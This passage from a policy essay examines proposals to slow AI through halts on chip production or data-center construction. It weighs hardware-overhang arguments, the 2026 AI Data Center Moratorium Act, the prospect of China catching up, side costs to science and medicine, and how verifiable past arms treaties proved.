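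One reader of the AI Impacts post objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which a ban stops, whereas the bottleneck in AI may be computing, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The objection is sound for price-performance, but that accounts for only the 4.5-fold part of the overhang. Heninger's search does not rule out an overhang, since he found few technologies that had been paused and then fully released. He considers an overhang plausible, but not the likely outcome.

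Some people have used the overhang argument to defend building AI as quickly as possible. They argue that if the smartest AI always needs most of the world's computing, no breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of copies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods, reject this argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, published on their book's website. They mainly reply that intelligence probably has thresholds. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computers might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon let thousands of smarter ones run on the same hardware, in which case racing would not keep progress gradual.

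Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy, so the end of training frees a large amount of hardware. Running a network takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, so a cluster that trains a model on 300 billion tokens in 100 days could then process roughly 9 billion tokens a day, about as many as 600,000 people speak. Memory limits would lower that number when the model writes text.

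Yudkowsky and Soares add that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This is evidence about his sincerity, but it does not show the argument is wrong.

A halt to AI chip production is less likely than a ban on training to be followed by a jump in AI progress, because no stock of unused chips builds up. Algorithms would still improve, however. If they improved threefold a year, five years of progress would be equivalent to having 243 times as much computing, or about 16 times if the halt cut the pace in half. Developers would use some of those gains immediately on the computers they already had, so only part of the progress would arrive in a jump afterward.

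Banning data centers while leaving chip factories running would be the worst combination, because manufacturers could keep stockpiling chips as long as someone was willing to pay for them.

### A moratorium on data centers

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez launched a bill to ban new data-center construction (Daly, 2026, *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*). Slowing AI is one of its stated purposes. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, also lists protecting workers, electricity prices and the environment.

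The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a 2026 bill, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States. A site would count as an AI data center if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It would also count if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had either liquid cooling or racks supplied with at least 20 kilowatts.

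The bill would also affect other computing, though gamers would lose nothing directly. The Frontier supercomputer exceeds both power limits, and the definition makes no exception for science, so the Department of Energy could not upgrade it. Large web companies run AI models in many of their ordinary data centers, so they could not be sure which ones they were still allowed to expand.

The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, protected workers from losing their jobs to AI, shared the industry's wealth and gave communities a veto over new sites. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. A large overhang would require a sudden full release, which these conditions make unlikely.

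The rule would work quickly because it covers projects already under way. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying GPUs in large numbers takes about half a year and building a data center takes one to two years. A ban on new projects alone would let the unfinished ones open. If computing kept growing 2.6-fold a year in the meantime, there could be 2.6 to 6.8 times as much of it by the time growth stopped. In the AI Futures estimate, a two-year difference in timing meant the difference between a delay of about one year and a delay of nine.

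Still, the moratorium would fall well short of the complete stop in that estimate. Existing data centers would keep running. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that companies would invest in research that makes better use of existing computers, and in power supplies for when construction could resume. They could also improve the software around a finished model, such as the programs that let it use tools, without any new buildings. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls the moratorium an indirect way to slow AI, since it regulates buildings to limit computing, which is in turn meant to pause the growth of AI's abilities. The essay says there is no realistic way to stop data centers from spreading to other countries.

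The bill addresses that problem by banning exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for use in AI data centers unless the receiving country has comparable laws. Probably no country would qualify at first. It is unclear from the text how far the ban would reach chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to a third country. Existing export controls cover some of those chips, but Chinese companies have obtained restricted hardware anyway.

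Opponents focused on China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the bill was "an outright declaration of war on computation in America" and would hand China the lead (*AI Relies on Data Centers*, 2026). Democratic senators John Fetterman and Mark Warner also opposed the bill, which Warner called "idiocy".

The critics don't give the numbers needed to estimate how soon China would catch up. In mid-2025, the US had about five times as much AI computing capacity as China. If the US stopped adding capacity and China's grew 2.6-fold a year, the gap would close in 1.7 years. If China's grew by only 50% a year, which is possible while it lacks the best equipment, it would take four years. The American lead has probably grown since then, which would add some time. The argument that China would catch up is therefore strong against a long moratorium by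 the US alone and much weaker against a short one.

### Costs to everyone else

A freeze on all chip progress would affect far more than AI. If other chips also improve 1.35-fold a year, then after five years every buyer would get 4.5 times less computing per dollar than they would have without the freeze. Gwern expected the burden to fall heavily on poor countries and on cheap processors built into other products, and he pointed out that slower economic growth causes deaths. But existing phones and hospital scanners would work as well as before, and many chips in cars and appliances are made with old processes that a freeze on new ones would not affect.

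A freeze in chip progress would delay improvements in weather forecasting. A forecast model divides the air into boxes. Halving the width, length and height of each box gives eight times as many boxes, and the program usually has to take twice as many time steps, so the work grows 16-fold. If computing per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, a center with a fixed budget can afford that after about nine years. A five-year freeze would extend the wait to about 14 years. But weather and climate models traditionally depend on FP64 arithmetic, which new GPUs have neglected, so some of these scientists have already missed the improvement that a freeze would take away.

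Slowing all chip progress would deprive medical researchers of faster protein simulations and of the AI tools that better chips would have made possible. A measure aimed only at AI would also deprive them of those tools. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares a pause in AI now with a pause in electricity in 1880, on the grounds that AI would supply nearly all future growth. The comparison assumes that AI will matter as much as electricity did. Someone who believes that could still accept the loss if they also expect a high risk of human extinction, while someone who doubts both would expect a pause to do little good or harm.

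A general freeze would halt hardware progress for all these users and, by the rough calculation above, delay AI by six months to a year. A limit on AI chips could instead restrict the number of chips, which accounts for more of the growth, and spare most other buyers. Regulators could, for example, limit high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which go almost entirely to AI. AI companies would certainly look for another way to give their chips fast memory.

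### Who would have to agree

Gwern's point about concentration is stronger now than in 2012. So few companies supply AI chips, lithography machines and fast memory that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States could stop most of the world's production of AI chips if they acted together. They have good reasons not to, because these companies are among the most valuable in their economies and governments usually pay to attract chip factories. New York State, for example, reportedly contributed about $1 billion to a GlobalFoundries plant.

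The findings in the U.S. Senate bill cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies joined, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who made a similar statement about other countries. These promises commit them to little until others act. Barnett and Scher rate a worldwide halt as the safest of the four futures they compare, but they list the difficulty of implementing it among its main drawbacks and do not consider it a complete strategy.

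Earlier arms agreements give mixed evidence on whether limits on technology hold. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 nearly stopped the construction of battleships for more than a decade, but its members looked for ways around it. The United States designed better ships within the permitted weight, much as Nvidia designed chips for China just under each American export threshold. Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually left the treaty. The Soviet Union went further, running a large secret biological weapons program after the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

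A chip factory is much harder to hide than a laboratory. Gwern describes one Intel plant with 400,000 square feet of clean rooms and another factory that drew 55 to 65 megawatts. Inspectors could also ask ASML where it had sent its chipmaking machines. Finished chips are easier to conceal, as smuggling into China shows, so an agreement to stop production would be easier to check than one about how countries use the chips they already have.

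Different terms would also favor different countries. A freeze on new manufacturing processes would favor China, because its chipmaker SMIC could catch up with TSMC's existing methods while TSMC could not introduce new ones. A halt to the production of AI chips would favor the United States, which has more of them. An agreement combining the two would have to settle whether China could keep building factories until it reached the level at which everyone else had stopped.
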